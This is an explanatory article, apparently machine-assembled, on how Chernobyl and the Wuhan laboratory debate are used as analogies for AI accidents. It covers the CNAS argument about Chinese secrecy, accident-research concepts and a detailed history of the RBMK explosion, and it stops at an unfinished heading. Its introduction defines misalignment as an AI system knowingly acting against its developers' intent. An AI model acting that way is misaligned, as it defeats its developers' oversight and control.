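# Chernobyl and the Wuhan laboratory debate as analogies for AI accidents

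## Why Chernobyl and Wuhan are cited in debates about AI

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. In December 2019, doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan recorded the first known cases of COVID-19, and the resulting pandemic killed millions of people. Investigators agree on the broad course of the Chernobyl disaster but not on how the pandemic began. It may have started with zoonotic spillover, the passage of a virus from an animal to a human, perhaps at a Wuhan market that sold live animals. It may instead have started with a research-related incident, in which laboratory work or field sampling caused the first human infection, whether or not anyone had altered the virus. The laboratory at the centre of the dispute is the Wuhan Institute of Virology (WIV), which studies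 bat coronaviruses.

Writers on AI risk often cite Chernobyl and Wuhan, though neither event involved artificial intelligence. In both cases people were working with a powerful technology under a government that controlled what anyone could say about it, and an accident whose effects crossed borders happened, or may have happened. "Accident" has a fairly narrow sense here. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, reserves the word for harm caused by unintentional failure where the developers meant well. This definition excludes misuse, in which people do harm on purpose, and misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intent.

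### The argument that joins the two cases

The best-known attempt to draw one lesson from both events is *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, published in Foreign Affairs in May 2023. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley wrote it as researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They note that the arms race held everyone's attention during the Cold War, but the worst nuclear catastrophe happened at an obscure power station. They suspect that governments worried about autonomous weapons may similarly overlook the calamity that engineers could cause by accident. They concede that AI systems do not explode, but software has already done large unintended damage. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine in 2017, spread beyond its target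 and infected computers around the world.

What follows in the article is really several claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest.

The first is that Chinese officials risk their jobs by reporting bad news, so they suppress it, and the problem has grown by the time their superiors have to act. Drexel and Kelley trace this pattern through the famine of 1959 to 1961, the contaminated blood that infected at least a million people with HIV in the 1990s, and the SARS outbreak of 2002, which by their account the government covered up for about four months. They count the first weeks of COVID-19 as the latest example.

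Their second claim is that countries don't learn from disasters they hide. When a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, the accident filled the American news and state legislators began work on new safety rules. In China, they argue, the state keeps most such events out of the media and soon shuts down any outcry it does allow. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the authorities buried the wreckage. They call the result "disaster amnesia" and think it explains why the Chinese public is so optimistic about new technology. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents expected more benefit than risk from AI, against 35 percent of Americans. The survey cannot show what causes this optimism, though. The article also offers a second explanation, that China climbed out of poverty during a period of rapid technical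 progress. People who lived through that might be optimistic even if the press were free.

Another argument is that a challenger trying to catch up in a technology race will accept more risk than established powers, which tend to be cautious. China is the challenger in AI. The evidence for this argument is thinner than for the other claims. Drexel and Kelley cite the Great Leap Forward (Mao Zedong's campaign of forced industrialisation), the one-child policy, and a rocket that crashed into a Chinese town in 1996 during a rush into the commercial satellite business, but only the rocket case looks much like a contest over a new technology.

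From these premises, Drexel and Kelley conclude that the danger of AI accidents is "most severe in China". In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley compared China's position in AI with the Soviet Union's in nuclear power. Drexel repeated the conclusion a year later, with Caleb Withers, in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which calls the "outsized likelihood" of an AI catastrophe starting in China perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the problem.

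People who cite the original article often omit two of its qualifications. Drexel and Kelley write that COVID-19 "may well have been" the result of a high-tech accident, but they do not assert that it came from a laboratory, and they blame the Chinese government for withholding the information needed to find out. They also grant that disasters could strike anywhere and that the United States faces a high risk of damaging failures because it leads in building new AI systems.

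They also anticipate two objections. The first is that China regulates AI more readily than the United States does. They answer that much of this regulation only keeps companies obedient to the government and competitive with Western firms. China has since gained a network of AI institutions, CnAISDA, which represents it abroad and advises the government (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The second objection is that China lags behind and so lacks the riskiest systems. They reply that engineers can steal or copy an advanced model and remove its safety features.

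*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a different complaint, listing the article among writings whose talk of an arms race with China serves to justify abandoning long-established standards of acceptable risk. That seems a little unfair to Drexel and Kelley, who tell American companies and the American government to do more about safety. But they also recommend restricting the flow of AI research to China and monitoring foreign laboratories, and a reader who wants the United States to hurry could certainly find encouragement in that advice.

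### Other lessons from the same events

Some people cite Chernobyl for reasons other than secrecy. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside use it in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) to show that an organisation can fail catastrophically even without competitive pressure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the head of one AI company, whom he did not name, privately regards a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case because governments would then regulate AI (*"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). By contrast, a Just Security essay, *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), warns that public anger after a disaster would cripple AI development as it once stalled nuclear power.

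These lessons seem to conflict. Drexel and Kelley treat haste as a source of danger, whereas Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside cite Chernobyl as an accident at a plant that faced no international competition. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, repeats the finding that a culture of rushed work in the Soviet Union contributed to the accident. They could all be right if the hurry came from domestic output targets rather than foreign rivals. Reasoning about AI can't settle whether it did, because that depends on what happened at the plant.

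### How an argument from analogy works

Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between two sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. A reactor and a language model have almost nothing in common, but the relation between a frightened engineer and his superior might be the same at a nuclear plant and an AI lab. In the usual terms, given by Gentner and Smith (2012) in *Analogical Reasoning*, the more familiar case is the source (or base), the case under discussion is the target, and whatever a person concludes about the target by completing the pattern is a candidate inference. When they compare an electric circuit to a plumbing system, for example, plumbing is the source.

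"Candidate" is the right word, because plenty of such inferences are bad ones. Any two things share countless features, and a rule that let people reason from any shared feature to any further one would license nearly everything. The philosopher Mary Hesse pictured an analogy as a table with two columns, one for each case. The similarities run across the table, from column to column. Down each column run the connections among the features of a single case, and on her account those connections have to be causal for the argument to carry weight. Set out in steps, the reasoning goes like this:

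1. In the source case, some feature brought about the outcome.
2. The target case has that feature too.
3. Nothing peculiar to the target would stop the feature from having the same effect.
4. So the target is liable to the same outcome.

The first step takes most of the work, and people who argue by analogy often skip it. The Chernobyl reactor contained graphite, a poorly prepared night shift was running the test, and the government kept secrets. The graphite is irrelevant to an argument about AI, and the secrecy is relevant only if it helped cause the explosion or made the consequences worse. The third step also matters. For example, if outsiders can probe an AI model in ways that nobody outside the Soviet nuclear industry could probe a reactor, a secretive developer might not be able to hide a flaw for long.

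One well-documented disaster shows that a mechanism is possible, but not that it is common or that it is more common in one kind of country than in another. Drexel and Kelley conclude that the danger is greatest in China. Two disasters under authoritarian governments could not establish this, even if everything said about them were correct, because the comparison also requires evidence about accidents in open societies.

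Some people mention Chernobyl without arguing from its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes using analogies to suggest ideas from using them to justify conclusions, though it allows that the two overlap. In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his part in developing modern AI, predicted a large-scale incident within that year or the next. His examples, in Booth (2026), *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*, were temporary blackouts of power or financial systems. Hinton called this an AI Chernobyl, but according to InternetUA's *«На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль»* (2026) he was referring to the scale of the consequences. Someone who uses the name this way makes no claim about Soviet institutions, so the history of the plant cannot refute the comparison.

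### Cause, handling and aftermath

Much of the confusion about the two cases comes from failing to separate what caused the accident, how the authorities handled it once it had begun, and what other people, in the same country or elsewhere, did afterwards. A government can behave disgracefully after an accident that its secrecy played no part in causing, and it can respond well to one that its secrecy caused.

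The claim that officials hide bad news applies to both the causes of an accident and its aftermath. Officials who hide a warning beforehand leave a known defect in place, and officials who hide the casualty list afterward delay the evacuation. Disaster amnesia is part of the aftermath, but it also becomes a cause if the next accident happens because nobody learned from the last one. The claim about racing concerns only causes.

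Drexel and Kelley describe Chernobyl more carefully than their conclusion might suggest. They attribute the disaster to a flawed reactor design and a series of operator mistakes, then say that authoritarian bungling made it worse, which is a claim about how the authorities handled the disaster. A stronger version of their argument would need Soviet secrecy to be one of the causes as well, and whether it was is a separate question.

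The separation matters even more for Wuhan because the cause is unknown. If the virus came from a research-related incident, the pandemic was a technological accident and belongs beside Chernobyl under all three headings. If it came from an animal at a market, it is not evidence of how laboratories fail, though Chinese officials' treatment of early reports would be just as relevant to the question of handling. Drexel and Kelley's phrase "from Chernobyl to COVID", used near the end of their article, therefore holds for crisis management whatever the virus's origin. Whether it also holds for accidents with advanced technology depends on whether the virus came from research, which is unresolved.

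"Authoritarian state" is also an imprecise name for the supposed cause. The argument depends on centrally controlled institutions, meaning organisations in which a single political authority controls the staff, information and public statements, with no independent check. The Soviet Union and China have had many of these, and democracies can have some too, for instance within a military programme.

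### Three concepts from accident research

People who study industrial disasters have spent decades examining why organisations fail, and writers on AI often borrow three of their ideas.

Safety culture means the shared habits by which an organisation puts safety ahead of output and lets bad news reach its leaders. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced the term in its 1986 report on Chernobyl. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside list some of the signs: leaders who are visibly committed to safety, individuals who take personal responsibility for it, and staff who can raise a problem without fear of retribution. Political secrecy could plausibly weaken safety culture, since a worker who fears the security police has an extra reason to keep quiet, but fear of a boss is enough to silence people. *Unsafe at any AUC* recalls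 that the chief operating officer of Meta named her conference room "Only Good News".

A normal accident is one that should be expected in a system whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly linked. The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote in response to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee. Tight linkage means that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, a yellow maintenance tag hung over the lights that showed the position of a valve, so the operators did not notice that the valve was closed. Perrow argued that some accidents of this sort will happen whoever runs the plant, even in a country with a free press. Other researchers consider this too pessimistic.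 They point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and dangerous but go for long periods without catastrophe, and they credit the habit of studying every near miss.

The third idea, normalisation of deviance, is the gradual acceptance of a breach of safety rules because earlier breaches did no harm. Another sociologist, Diane Vaughan, developed it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the American space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, three months before Chernobyl. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor found the damage a little easier to accept, until a launch in unusually cold weather killed all seven crew members. The engineers and managers had recorded the damage and discussed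 it in formal reviews, so the process did not depend on concealment.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way, and that an organisation can follow every safety procedure and still cause a catastrophe. Their evidence comes from three cases in which American organisations were responsible: Challenger, Three Mile Island and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner.

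## How the Chernobyl reactor ran out of control

Unit 4 at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet reactor type that used graphite to sustain the nuclear reaction and ordinary water to carry off the heat. At full power it produced 3,200 megawatts of heat, and its turbines turned about a third of that into electricity. The standard technical account of the accident is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), better known as INSAG-7. INSAG, the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote it to correct its own 1986 report. The volume also contains two Soviet investigations, which disagree on some points. A commission under the nuclear engineer Nikolai Shteynberg wrote one, and a working group under Armen Abagyan, the head of a nuclear research institute, wrote the other.

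### How operators control a chain reaction

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split and release heat along with two or three new neutrons. If on average exactly one of these splits another nucleus, the chain reaction continues at a steady rate. If more than one does, the power rises. Physicists measure this imbalance as reactivity, which is zero when the power is constant. At a reactivity of 0.001, each generation of neutrons is about 0.1% larger than the last.

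New neutrons move too fast to split uranium-235 efficiently, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In an RBMK the moderator is graphite. Operators raise and lower the power with control rods, which contain a strong absorber of neutrons. Pulling a rod out adds reactivity and pushing it in removes reactivity. In an emergency they scram the reactor, which means driving all the available rods in together.

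One generation of neutrons follows another in about a thousandth of a second, far too quickly for control rods or operators to respond. Reactors are controllable only because around half a percent of the neutrons are delayed. These come from the decay of the fragments that fission leaves behind, typically some seconds later. While the reaction depends on delayed neutrons to grow, it can grow only as fast as they appear. Once the reactivity exceeds the delayed share, the reaction can grow from prompt neutrons alone, which fission releases immediately.

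A textbook calculation shows how much this matters. Let the delayed fraction be 0.005, the time between generations 0.001 seconds and the reactivity 0.0075. The prompt neutrons then have a surplus of 0.0075 − 0.005 = 0.0025 in each generation, and the time in which power multiplies by *e* (about 2.7) is

T = 0.001 / 0.0025 = 0.4 seconds.

If the power multiplies by *e* every 0.4 seconds, it grows by a factor of *e*⁵, or about 150, in two seconds. If the reactivity is instead 0.0025, the prompt neutrons can't sustain the reaction by themselves, and growth depends on the delayed neutrons, which lag by about 13 seconds on average. In the simplest model, the power roughly doubles at the start and then takes over ten seconds to multiply by each further factor of *e*. A 150-fold rise takes about a minute, which gives a crew or an automatic system time to respond.

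The numbers in this example are round but realistic. *On the possible physical mechanism of Chernobyl catastrophe*, a paper that rejects the official explanation of the accident, gives the delayed fraction in Unit 4 as 0.0045.

A reactor's behavior also depends on its recent power level. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays over several hours into xenon-135, a strong neutron absorber. At steady power, xenon decays or absorbs neutrons as fast as it forms. When operators cut the power, fewer neutrons are available to destroy xenon, but the iodine left over from higher power keeps producing it. As *Physics-Informed Unit Commitment Framework for Nuclear Reactors* (2025) explains, xenon accumulates for several hours after a power reduction and limits how far operators can raise the power again. To maintain power despite this effect, which engineers call xenon poisoning, operators have to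 pull out control rods.

### The two design faults

In most Western power reactors, the same water cools the core and moderates the reaction by slowing neutrons. If the water boils away, the neutrons stay fast and the chain reaction weakens. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons even if the water boils away, and the water affects the reaction mainly by absorbing neutrons. Steam absorbs far fewer. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported in August 1986 that wherever bubbles form, the spare neutrons speed up the reaction. Engineers call the bubbles voids, and the void coefficient is the change in reactivity as they form. If it is positive, steam raises the power, which makes more steam. John Lamarsh's 1975 American textbook called this "obviously not a desirable state of affairs".

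As the fuel gets hotter, it lowers the rate of fission, which counteracts the effect of steam. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*, the fuel effect is stronger at normal power, but below about 20 percent of full power the steam effect dominates and an RBMK reactor becomes prone to sudden power surges.

The void coefficient rose as the fuel aged. A newly loaded core held about 240 extra absorbers and had a negative coefficient. Operators removed the absorbers as the fuel burned, and by April 1986 Unit 4 had one left. The IAEA advisers report that a complete loss of cooling water from a core in regular use would have added reactivity equal to four or five times the delayed fraction, while the runaway in the textbook example took only one and a half times that fraction. The designers had calculated that a reactor would eventually shut itself down if it lost its water. Shteynberg's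 commission attributes the high coefficient to the designers' wish to get as much energy as possible from each load of fuel.

The control rods had a separate fault. Most had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When an operator raised a rod, graphite instead of water filled the space it left, so that moving the rod had a larger effect on reactivity. But the graphite was shorter than the seven-metre core. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water at each end. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed the lower water out of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so this added reactivity at the bottom of the core just as the absorber was entering at the top. Investigators call this effect a positive scram.

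In a small reactor the absorber at the top might have compensated, but the RBMK core was so large (nearly 12 metres across) that its upper and lower halves could behave almost like two separate reactors. The rods were also slow, taking 18 seconds to go all the way in, because the water in their narrow channels resisted them.

The effect of a scram therefore depended on where the rods were when it began. The plant tracked this with the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption still inside the core. Normal operation required a margin of 26 to 30 rods. Below 26, the crew needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and at 15 they had to shut the reactor down at once. The Shteynberg commission cites calculations, made after the accident, of how the margin changed the effect of a scram. With a margin of about 30 rods, a scram cut reactivity strongly.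 With 15, it did little in the first six seconds, and with 7 it added reactivity for the first eight.

The crew knew none of this. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the fatal test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the 26-rod and 15-rod limits dated from a 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant, and that staff thought they were meant to keep the power evenly spread through the core. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the IAEA advisers also concluded that the operators understood the limits this way. The control desk did not display the margin, which a computer about 50 metres away took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate.

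### The night of 25 to 26 April 1986

A nuclear plant needs electricity to pump cooling water even after the reactor has stopped. Chernobyl had diesel generators in case the outside supply failed, but they took time to start. The designers proposed to fill the gap with the turbine, which would keep spinning for a while after its steam was cut off and could generate enough current for some of the pumps. This was a reasonable safety measure, but Unit 4 entered service in December 1983 before anyone had shown that it worked there. In a 1982 trial at Unit 3, the current did not hold up for long enough, and the plant tried again with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the staff planned the next attempt for the hours just before Unit 4 closed for maintenance on 25 April. They meant to run the test with the reactor producing at least 700 megawatts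 of heat.

The operators began to reduce power at 01:06 on 25 April, with a margin of 31 rods. By 03:47 the reactor was at half power. As xenon accumulated, the margin shrank, reaching 13.2 rods at 07:10. This was below the limit at which the rules required an immediate shutdown, but the operators kept the reactor running. They had some reason to distrust the figure, because the computer program had left out the twelve automatic control rods, but Shteynberg's commission assumes that they broke the rule knowingly.

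At 14:00 the operators disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required, so that it would not force water into the circuit. The controller of the Kiev electricity grid then asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor ran at half power for another nine hours. Abagyan's group calculated that by 22:00 the margin had almost returned to its starting value. The xenon that troubled the crew later came from the new reduction in power, which began at 23:10 with a margin of 26 rods, and not from the delay. The delay did leave the test to the night shift.

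At 00:28, with the reactor at about 500 megawatts, the crew switched from one automatic control system to another and the power collapsed to 30 megawatts. The IAEA's advisers called this an operator's error in 1986 but doubted it by 1992. Dyatlov told them that the control system had not worked properly. The Shteynberg commission says in one passage that an engineer corrected an imbalance too slowly and in another that the cause is unknown.

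The crew then tried to raise the power again. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* attributes the difficulty to xenon, reduced steam in the core, and cooler graphite. The crew compensated by pulling out more and more control rods. At 01:03 they steadied the reactor at about 200 megawatts, roughly 6 percent of full power, and decided to run the test at that level.

The operators had to rely partly on intuition. The control system that used detectors inside the core worked only above 10 percent of full power. The detectors outside the core could not show how power was distributed between top and bottom. That distribution was then very uneven, with a peak in each half and the most xenon between them. The IAEA's advisers estimated that an operator in this position might have to make 1,000 adjustments an hour.

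The crew switched on the seventh of the reactor's eight pumps at 01:03 and the last at 01:07. The core held hardly any steam because so much water was flowing through it and the reactor was producing so little heat. But the water entered the core only about 3°C below boiling point, so a small rise in power could now turn a great deal of it into steam.

At 01:22:30 the plant's computer recorded the state of the reactor on tape, but nobody calculated the margin from that recording until after the accident. It was eight rods, or six to eight by the Abagyan group's estimate. The rules required at least 15.

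The test began at 01:23:04, when the crew shut off the steam to the turbine. Four of the pumps slowed with the turbine, and the flow of water fell by 10 to 15 percent over the next 35 seconds. At 01:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed AZ-5, the scram button. Nobody has established why. The Soviet account of 1986 suggested that a rise in power had alarmed the crew, but the Shteynberg commission found no such rise in the records and nothing else that required action. He may have pressed it because the test was finished.

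As the rods started down, reactivity fell at the top of the core and rose at the bottom, and nearly all the power shifted into the lowest two metres or so. At 01:23:43 alarms signalled that the power was too high and climbing too fast. Fuel at the bottom overheated, broke apart and burst the tubes that held it. The water flashed into steam, and the surge spread through the whole core because of the void coefficient, while the rods still had most of their 18-second descent to go. The directors of three leading Soviet institutes, including Abagyan, agreed in a 1990 letter that the surge ended as a runaway on prompt neutrons, as in the 0.4-second example.

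The space around the core could withstand the steam from two burst tubes. The commission estimated that damage to three or four fuel assemblies was enough to destroy the reactor. The pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover, tore the remaining tubes and jammed the rods about halfway down. An alarm registered the rising pressure at 01:23:49, nine seconds after the engineer pressed the button. The operating log for 01:24 records severe shocks, and most witnesses reported two explosions.

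### Which rules the operators broke

Soviet delegates told the IAEA in 1986 that an extremely improbable series of violations by the operators had caused the accident, and the agency's advisers found this plausible. The advisers reexamined those violations in 1992.

| Alleged breach | Finding in the IAEA volume | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Running with a margin below 15 rods | Confirmed | Raised the void coefficient and left the rods where a scram added reactivity |
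| Running below 700 megawatts | Withdrawn: no such rule existed | Low power made the reactor unstable |
| Blocking the automatic shutdown for the loss of both turbines | Withdrawn: procedures required this at low power | None; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor earlier |
| Disconnecting the emergency cooling | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, according to the advisers; a breach, according to Shteynberg's commission | None |
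| Running all eight pumps | No rule forbade it, but the flow in some pumps exceeded a limit | Contested |
| Disabling the protection against low water in the steam drums | Withdrawn: the crew left it on the wrong setting, but it still worked | None |

Of the confirmed breaches, only the one involving the margin clearly mattered. The advisers also fault the crew for a decision that broke no operating rule. When the operators could not get back to 700 megawatts, they changed the test on the spot, although the reactor's condition was very different from what the plan assumed. The advisers write that the staff "did not stop and think", and call this the most reprehensible of the crew's actions. They add that with so many rods fully raised, a scram would have been too weak even without the rods' design fault.

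Shteynberg's commission is more lenient, and it has a good argument. An equipment failure could make the automatic system cut a normally running RBMK from full power, with a margin of 26 rods, to 200 or 300 megawatts. The procedures allowed this, but within about an hour xenon could bring the margin below 15. The crew would then have to shut the reactor down, which could set off the same kind of surge. On this view the 15-rod rule was dangerous as well as protective, because a crew that noticed the breach late and obeyed the rule would have pressed AZ-5. The commission suspects that a scram at any time after 00:30 on the night of the accident would have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this.

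The two judgements are compatible. The operators put the reactor into a state that a careful crew would have avoided, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown system could increase the reactor's power. Engineers had seen the control rods add reactivity in late 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4.

The investigations also bear on the role of haste, about which writers on AI disagree. Shteynberg's commission describes bonuses and penalties that rewarded plant staff for meeting electricity targets, and it believes that a long habit of reaching the set goal no matter what influenced the crew that night. It finds the same priorities in the reactor's design. The designers avoided abrupt shutdowns where they could because RBMK plants supplied a large share of the power on their grids, and they left operators to adjust some safety settings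 by hand so that the reactor would not stop unnecessarily. All these pressures were domestic, and none involved a race with another country.

### What investigators still dispute

The IAEA advisers say that nobody knows for certain what started the final surge, but they consider the positive scram "probably a decisive contributory factor". The support for this explanation comes largely from ruling out other causes. The Kurchatov Institute, which had scientific responsibility for the RBMK, compared 13 possible causes, including sabotage, a hydrogen explosion and a failure of the pumps, with the plant's records. Only the effect of the rods' graphite sections fitted the data.

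The institute that had designed the reactor disagreed. Its calculations confirmed that the rods shifted the power downwards, but it concluded that the surge would have been too small to damage the fuel without some additional disturbance, perhaps in the pumps. This conclusion suited the designers, but that does not prove it wrong. Shteynberg's commission rejected it because the calculations were not reliable enough and because nobody had produced quantitative evidence of another disturbance in four years.

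Better computer models may not settle the matter. Abagyan's group compared three models, whose estimates of the peak ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times the initial power. None reproduced the alarms that sounded three seconds after the scram. The results depend heavily on how the power was distributed beforehand, which is poorly recorded. In one set of calculations, varying the initial distribution by 20 percent changed the number of fuel assemblies that reached the point of destruction from 5 to 40. The program that logged the plant's data had also stopped three times in the last hour, and it did not record the reactor's power.

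Dyatlov objected to a different part of the account, the claim that the high flow of water had brought the coolant close to boiling at the entrance to the core and so made the reactor unstable. He denied this in a 1995 article for Nuclear Engineering International, and had written to the head of the IAEA about it in 1987. If he was right, the crew's use of all eight pumps did less harm than the advisers believed. The Shteynberg commission accepts that the water was close to boiling but mainly blames the low power, and it thinks the additional flow may, if anything, have hindered the surge.

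The advisers thought the exact trigger was unimportant for the safety of other reactors. A pump failure or a burst tube could have set off almost the same accident in a reactor in that condition, so the design needed correcting whatever the trigger was.

### Repairs to the other RBMK reactors

Soviet engineers announced the main corrections within six weeks of the explosion. To reduce the void coefficient, they first put 80 to 90 more absorbers into each core. They also started raising the fuel's uranium-235 content from 2 to 2.4 percent, which made up for the neutrons the absorbers took. Together with a larger rod margin, the absorbers reduced the void effect from about five times the delayed neutron fraction to about equal to it. The IAEA advisers, who relied on Soviet officials for information about these measures, warned that the benefit of the richer fuel would disappear if plants used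 it to keep fuel in the core longer.

New control rods had a longer absorbing section and left no column of water at the bottom for the graphite to displace. Modified drives cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12. Each reactor also received 24 emergency rods that go in within 2.5 seconds because they travel through gas, with only a thin film of water to cool the channel wall.

Other changes affected how operators ran the reactors. The normal margin rose to between 43 and 48 rods and the shutdown limit to 30, and a display in the control room now showed the current figure. Disabling the emergency protection now required two keys. The operating instructions also set a new minimum of 700 megawatts for steady running. The crew of Unit 4 had been accused of breaking this rule, although it did not exist at the time of the accident.

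Abagyan's group ran its three models again with the new design and found that the reactor shut down quickly enough. This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the same models had failed to reproduce the surge of 1986, but in full-scale tests at the Ignalina and Leningrad plants in 1987 and 1988, the fast rods performed as the engineers had predicted. Some weaknesses remained. Most RBMKs could still cope with only two burst tubes at a time, though the new Unit 3 at Smolensk could withstand nine or ten. Six of the oldest reactors had no reinforced compartments to contain a radioactive release. At those reactors, the engineers concentrated on inspecting the large pipes for cracks, hoping to make a break so unlikely that they could treat it as hypothetical.

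## What Soviet institutions knew, hid and admitted

By April 1986, Soviet engineers had been measuring the RBMK's steam effect for about thirteen years and had known for more than two that its control rods could add reactivity. The crew of Unit 4 did not know how dangerous either could be. Secrecy is part of the explanation, but only some of the failures before the accident involved hiding anything.

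### Warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel broke in Unit 1 of the Leningrad plant, the first of the RBMK series, and radioactivity escaped. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in the channel. The following May, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made the country's nuclear weapons and had overseen the design of the RBMK, set up a commission. The commission's advice makes little sense if a defective channel was the only problem. According to Shteynberg's later investigation, in the IAEA volume, the experts of 1976 worried about the reactivity that steam would add if the core lost its water. The Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, but nobody installed one until after Chernobyl.

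After the Leningrad accident, the plants moved to slightly richer fuel and a new automatic control system. If Dyatlov is right, the 15-rod limit also dates from this accident. But nobody told the people who ran the other RBMK plants what had really happened, so they received a limit without the reason for it. In July 1986, Chernobyl's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, told the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee) that people at his plant had never heard of the Leningrad accident, according to the meeting's minutes, the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986).

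The second warning came from the 1983 rod tests at Ignalina and Unit 4. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute wrote that the positive scram was extremely dangerous. It gave a turbine shutdown as an example and expected closer study to find other dangerous situations. It proposed new rods and, until they were ready, a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely.

On 2 February 1984 the institute that had designed the reactor wrote to other organisations and to every plant with an RBMK, saying it intended to let operators fully withdraw no more than 150 of the 211 rods and to keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core. The restriction never entered the operating procedures, and the designers did not change the rods. The IAEA's advisers found that people had widely assumed the dangerous conditions would never arise, and that the matter was "apparently" forgotten. The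 limit would not have been very good anyway, because Shteynberg's commission calculated that a crew could have obeyed it with a margin of only three to five rods. In 1977 the designers had also proposed that a scram should push the reactor's short rods up from below as well, which would have offset some of the effect, but most plants, including Chernobyl's Unit 4, never made the change.

Officials concealed the cause of the Leningrad accident. After the rod tests, the designers did send out a letter, but nobody explained it to the operators or made sure that anyone acted on it.

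### What the KGB reported

The KGB, the Soviet security police, watched the Chernobyl plant from the start of its construction. According to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, its network there had 17 agents and 58 informants. Ukraine has since declassified much of what they reported. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU Archive declassified details of construction and Chernobyl disaster* describes the second volume of declassified documents, which contains 229.

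The early reports concern poor construction. In December 1978 a local KGB officer reported that a platform in the machine hall stood 100 millimetres out of place, and warned that part of the structure could collapse. According to the translation in the Digital Archive, the client's technical inspector had demanded repairs more than once, but the builders had made none. Two months later, in the KGB's *Construction Flaws at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant* (1979), Yuri Andropov, the KGB head and future Soviet leader, told the party's Central Committee that Unit 2 had misaligned pillars and missing connections that could lead to accidents. He added that the Ukrainian party leadership already knew. According to a historian's introduction to the KGB (1979) memo, the Central Committee filed it away.

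This document warned Moscow about poor construction in the turbine hall at Unit 2, including crooked pillars. People often cite it as proof that Moscow had fair warning of the accident, but those defects had nothing to do with the explosion at Unit 4.

In May 1983 a Moscow KGB officer called Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl the most dangerous nuclear plants in the country, because their oldest reactors had no system for flooding the core in an emergency and builders could not put a protective shell around an RBMK reactor (Samoilov (1983), in *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*). In August 1984 another officer wrote that pipe joints had ruptured at Chernobyl and that the plant had kept running because it belonged to the Ministry of Energy and supplied the grid (Turko (1984), in *Report from Colonel M.A. Turko*). Engineers at Leningrad had prevented the same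 fault by fitting an extra sleeve over the joint. Turko asked the KGB office in Pripyat, the town beside the plant, for a careful study of Units 1 and 2.

Both officers feared a burst pipe. Neither mentioned the control rods, although Turko wrote six months after the designers sent their letter to the plants. The KGB's informants could spot a cracked joint more easily than a flaw in reactor physics. The officers passed what they learned to party officials or to each other.

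The KGB also helped keep accidents quiet. In September 1982 a fuel channel ruptured in Chernobyl's Unit 1 and released radioactive material. The authorities classified the accident (editors' note to KGB (1982)), and KGB officers took measures against panic and "provocative rumors" (Kyiv Post's *SBU releases part of classified documents about Chornobyl disaster* (2021)). The Ministry of Energy removed the chief engineer and reprimanded Bryukhanov without ever establishing the cause. After the 1986 disaster the head of the KGB complained that local officers had not kept headquarters informed about problems at the plants, according to the summary of his order in the Wilson Center's *28 Newly Translated Documents on Chernobyl, 1973-1991*.

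### Who was supposed to check

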